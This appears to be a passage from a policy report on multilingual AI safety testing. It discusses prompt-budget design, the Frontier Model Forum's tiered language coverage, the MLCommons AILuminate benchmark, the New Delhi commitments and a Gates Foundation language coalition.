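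A two-stage test would deal with much of this. The developer could first run 100 prompts in each of the 50 languages, using half its prompt budget. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers to similar prompts is probably below 3%. The other 5,000 prompts could then go to the languages with the worst first results and those with the most users.

### What developers have agreed to do

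Several organisations put forward plans for multilingual testing in 2026. All are voluntary, and none commits a developer to a particular language, number of prompts or acceptable rate of unsafe responses.

The Frontier Model Forum's July brief is about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out an advanced cyberattack. Tests for these are especially concentrated in English. That could lead developers to underestimate a model, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages. The Forum suggests that developers could sort languages into three tiers:

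- full coverage for high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources
- basic coverage for additional languages
- a minimum level of safety, plus research funding, for low-resource languages

Some such ranking is hard to avoid because these tests are expensive. Their writers and graders need both native fluency and expertise in weapons or hacking, and export-control law may restrict who can read the prompts. But if available resources help decide which languages get full coverage, Hausa will probably end up in the lowest tier, however many people speak it. The Forum doesn't define the minimum level of safety for that tier, so a developer could claim to have met it after very little testing.

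The Forum also wants tests to measure how much a model adds to what a person could find without it, which requires a comparison with web searches in the language being tested. A model might add more in a language with few technical pages online, although an attacker who also reads English could search in English instead.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese. According to the Forum's brief, MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. These would cover hundreds of millions more people, but none of the five is mainly a language of lower-HDI countries now that India is in the high-HDI band. The French and English tests can serve many people in lower-HDI countries if the prompts cover local dangers.

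At a summit in India in February, developers made a more specific promise, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the signatories, along with several Indian companies. The signatories agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Only the statistics have a deadline, the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. If companies break those statistics down by country and language, testers could weight results by actual use.

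The testing pledge may not lead to safety tests. India's technology ministry says the pledge is meant to ensure the "effectiveness" of AI systems across languages, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. A company could plausibly meet that aim by testing how well its model answers farming questions in Hindi. Nolan (2026) reported mixed reactions to the commitments in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped that binding international agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that many of the risks people had discussed at the summit were missing from the official outcome.

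The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme that the G7 started. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes that scheme as voluntary too, and estimates that a company needs three to four hours to complete its report. At the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. No signatory appears to have published a progress report on the testing pledge since then.

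Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the pledge but fear that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want local experts to help design and run the tests, companies to publish detailed results, and outside researchers to have access to models without companies choosing who gets it. If companies published results for each language, outsiders could weight the results as they choose and find the worst cases.

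Song and colleagues argue that models understand most low-resource languages too poorly for systematic safety tests, and propose working in phases. A model should first recognise a language's script and understand the language, then follow instructions and reason about context, then handle uncertainty. Full safety training and monitoring come last. Song and colleagues recommend measurable thresholds for language support but don't set any, and their proposal doesn't bind developers.

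The phased approach could save money, since a few dozen comprehension questions would show whether a larger safety test is worth running. But the result depends on the model as well as the language. In the Nigerian study, some models understood most of the Yoruba requests and others hardly any. A developer would therefore have to repeat the comprehension questions for every new model. Otherwise, people could start using a language that the developer still considers untestable.

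The largest recent effort aims mainly to make AI usable. In September, the Gates Foundation brought together 60 organisations that aim to help more than three billion people use AI in their own languages within five years. Pollard (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation had joined. He also described how a model could translate a pregnant Malawian woman's report that her water has broken as saying that she had "thrown away water", a dangerous error that tests of refusal would miss.

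The coalition's joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for benchmarks and for action to "ensure model-makers use them". One member, CODI (2026), has called on the technology companies involved to test their systems in low-resource languages. A secretariat will track each member's commitments, but members were still working out how to govern the coalition when it launched.
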